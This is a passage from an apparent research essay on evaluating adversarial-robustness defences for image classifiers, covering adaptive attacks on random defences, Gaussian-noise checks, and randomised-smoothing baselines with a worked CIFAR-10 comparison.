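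For random defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest another check that takes only a few lines of code. The tester fixes the noise to a single sample, which makes the network deterministic, and attacks it. Failure here suggests a fault in the attack. Once the attack works, the tester gradually restores the randomness and watches the success rate fall. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations within the budget on each image. If any succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improving.

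The attack also has to run for long enough. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. A random defence needs the same check on the number of noise draws per step. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a random defence built from filters, reports accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 draws. At ℓ∞ 8/255, accuracy fell by about 19 points between 5 and 20 draws, with more than six of those points lost between 10 and 20. The attack was still improving at 20 draws, so the true accuracy is probably even lower.

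The number of draws needed differs between defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), in its corrected account of the attack on that defence, reports no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* uses 20 draws in its main test but only five in its PGD tests, which run for up to 100 steps with five restarts. Its PGD results therefore deserve less weight, unless more draws turn out to make no difference.

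Errors in attack code can also make an attack look stronger than it is, as happened when the first version of that attack exceeded the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the final adversarial images and check them with a separate program that contains only the original defence and data. The same program can test both the new defence and the baseline.

Finally, an image should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack in the test. Reporting a separate average for each attack can lead to claims that one defence is better against attack X and the other against attack Y, which Carlini and colleagues consider useless when one of the attacks is weak. They also warn that a worthless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, while some of the strongest defences fail to satisfy some of them.

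### What accuracy in noise can reveal

A test that uses no attack takes much less compute. The tester adds Gaussian noise to the test images and checks whether the defended network is more accurate on them than the undefended one. With 1,000 images, six noise levels and ten draws at each level, this takes 60,000 runs of the network. A PGD attack on the same images with 100 steps and 20 draws per step takes two million gradient calculations.

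Ford and colleagues ran this test on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, total variation minimisation, and random resizing and padding. They also tested Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones, and a denoiser trained to preserve the network's internal signals. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, and stronger attacks had already shown that none improved adversarial robustness. Training on noise, by contrast, raised an ImageNet network's average accuracy on Gaussian-noised images from 40.3% to 67.5%.

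Ford and colleagues argue that the inventors of these defences could have discovered the problem themselves with a test like this, which seems fair. Under the half-space model, a defence that moves adversarial examples further away should also reduce errors in noise. If a defence is reported to move them further away but there is no sign of fewer errors in noise, that needs an explanation.

But every defence in that comparison was already known to fail. The study included no working ImageNet defence for comparison, because no robust adversarially trained ImageNet model was publicly available. The result therefore shows that failed defences do badly on the test, but not how often a working defence would also do badly.

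Failing this test is not enough on its own to reject a defence, because at least two good defences have failed it: the adversarially trained MNIST network, and the adversarially trained ImageNet network whose normalisation layers Nandy and colleagues had to recalibrate for noisy images.

The opposite error is more likely for defences related to smoothing. Noise training improves accuracy in noise more than adversarial training does, but it protects less against attacks. A denoiser should also do well in noise, since it is built to remove it. Carlini and colleagues therefore say that a defence should not be trained on the noise used to test its general robustness. They also show that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker does not search at random and may find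 one quickly.

The noise test is a reasonable first check on a defence that contains no noise or denoising. The tester should recheck the attack code if the result is poor, and still needs to run the attacks if the result is good.

### A worked comparison on CIFAR-10

The sixth step, certification, can sometimes settle which of two defences is more robust. "Ensemble everything everywhere", for example, claimed robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255. The comparison below is arithmetic on figures from separate papers and does not appear in any of them.

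On CIFAR-10, that budget fits inside an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so an image with a certified radius of 1.75 is safe against every perturbation in it. At that radius, Cohen and colleagues' plain method certified 10% of test images in 2019, and the adversarially trained version by Salman and colleagues certified 24%. The newer defence had 11% accuracy under the corrected attack of Zhang and colleagues.

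The 24% is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness, and the 11% is an upper bound on the other's. Better attacks can only widen the gap. In general, there are three possible outcomes:

| New defence's accuracy under attack | Conclusion at this budget |
|---|---|
| Below smoothing's certified accuracy | Smoothing is more robust, whatever attacks come later |
| Between smoothing's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack | Either could be more robust |
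| Above smoothing's accuracy under attack | The new defence leads for now, but a better attack could reverse this |

The comparison with Salman and colleagues' version falls in the first row, provided that sampling error does not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues attacked only 100 images, so a measured 11% is compatible with a true figure from about 6% to 19%. Salman and colleagues' 24% is outside that range, but the plain version's 10% is within it, so the certified figure is not enough to distinguish the plain version from the new defence. Plain smoothing may well be more robust, but showing this would require attacking both.

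The newer defence used a 152-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet, while the smoothed classifier used a 110-layer network without this pre-training, which should favour the newer defence. The certified figure comes from whichever smoothed model did best at that radius.

The newer defence is more accurate on clean images, however, classifying 88.9% of them correctly. Salman and colleagues' best model at radius 1.0 had a clean accuracy of 57.4%, and a model tuned for 1.75 is unlikely to do better. Even if we assume 57.4% for the smoothed classifier, the newer defence gives more correct answers overall until attackers perturb about 71% of the inputs. This break-even point is lower if smoothing's true robustness is higher than 24%. Many users would still prefer the newer defence, even though the smoothed classifier is more robust.

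The example also shows that certification helps little when the attack on the new defence is weak. Under AutoAttack, the same model had 61.8% accuracy. Without the adaptive attack, that would have looked like a large improvement over smoothing's 24%.

### Objections to the baseline

Many defences aim at ℓ∞, while smoothing's certificate is for ℓ2. Carlini and colleagues say that comparing defences under different norms is not meaningful. A tester can avoid this problem by attacking the baseline, whether a noise-trained network or a vote over noisy copies, in the same norm as the new defence. The certificate also carries over to ℓ∞ on small images, as in the worked comparison. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the required ℓ2 radius is 12.2, so the comparison has to rely on attacks.

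Trouble starts when a paper puts the two norms side by side without converting them. Meymani and Razavi-Far report that one smoothed CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 79.8% at a radius of 8/255, and about 11.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The first figure is for ℓ2 and the second for ℓ∞, which allows perturbations 55 times as long. (The study's certified radii have other problems, but this mismatch alone would explain most of the apparent contradiction.)

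Voting takes too much computation for many uses, including real-time systems and devices with little computing power, as Stalder and colleagues point out. This is a good reason not to deploy a vote over 100 copies, but a weaker reason to leave it out of an experiment, where certification happens only once, on a sample of test images. For a defence that runs the network once, the tester can use noise training or a single draw as the main baseline and report the vote separately, along with the computation it needs. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also needs only one run of the network, which Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage, and the comparison should include this.

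A defence can be worth having even if it does not beat noise. The bilateral filter did much worse than noise, but adding it to noise improved the results. Another defence might match noise under attack and keep more clean accuracy, or handle image damage such as fog, which classifiers handle worse after noise training. Comparing the defence with noise helps to establish these benefits. Researchers should state whether they have shown one of them or have shown that the new mechanism makes a classifier more robust than noise does.

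The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be that a bad baseline makes everything else look good.

Researchers may spend months tuning a new defence and only an afternoon tuning the Gaussian baseline, and readers can rarely tell. The new defence can then appear much better because the baseline used a fixed σ, a network trained without noise, or a figure copied from the wrong column. The remedy is to search the baseline's settings about as thoroughly as the new defence's, report the baseline's results at every noise level, and release both trained models so that others can attack them.

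Older defences in the comparison need the same care. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues insist that new papers list 80%. A weak attack on the baseline also makes the new defence look worse than it is. In one test by Lin, Guo and colleagues, JPEG compression kept 70.6% accuracy until they added an attack prepared for that strength of compression, which reduced accuracy to 58.5%.

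Even a well-tuned noise baseline is fairly easy to beat. A defence that keeps 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 is probably more robust than noise alone, but adversarial training would still do much better at that perturbation size.
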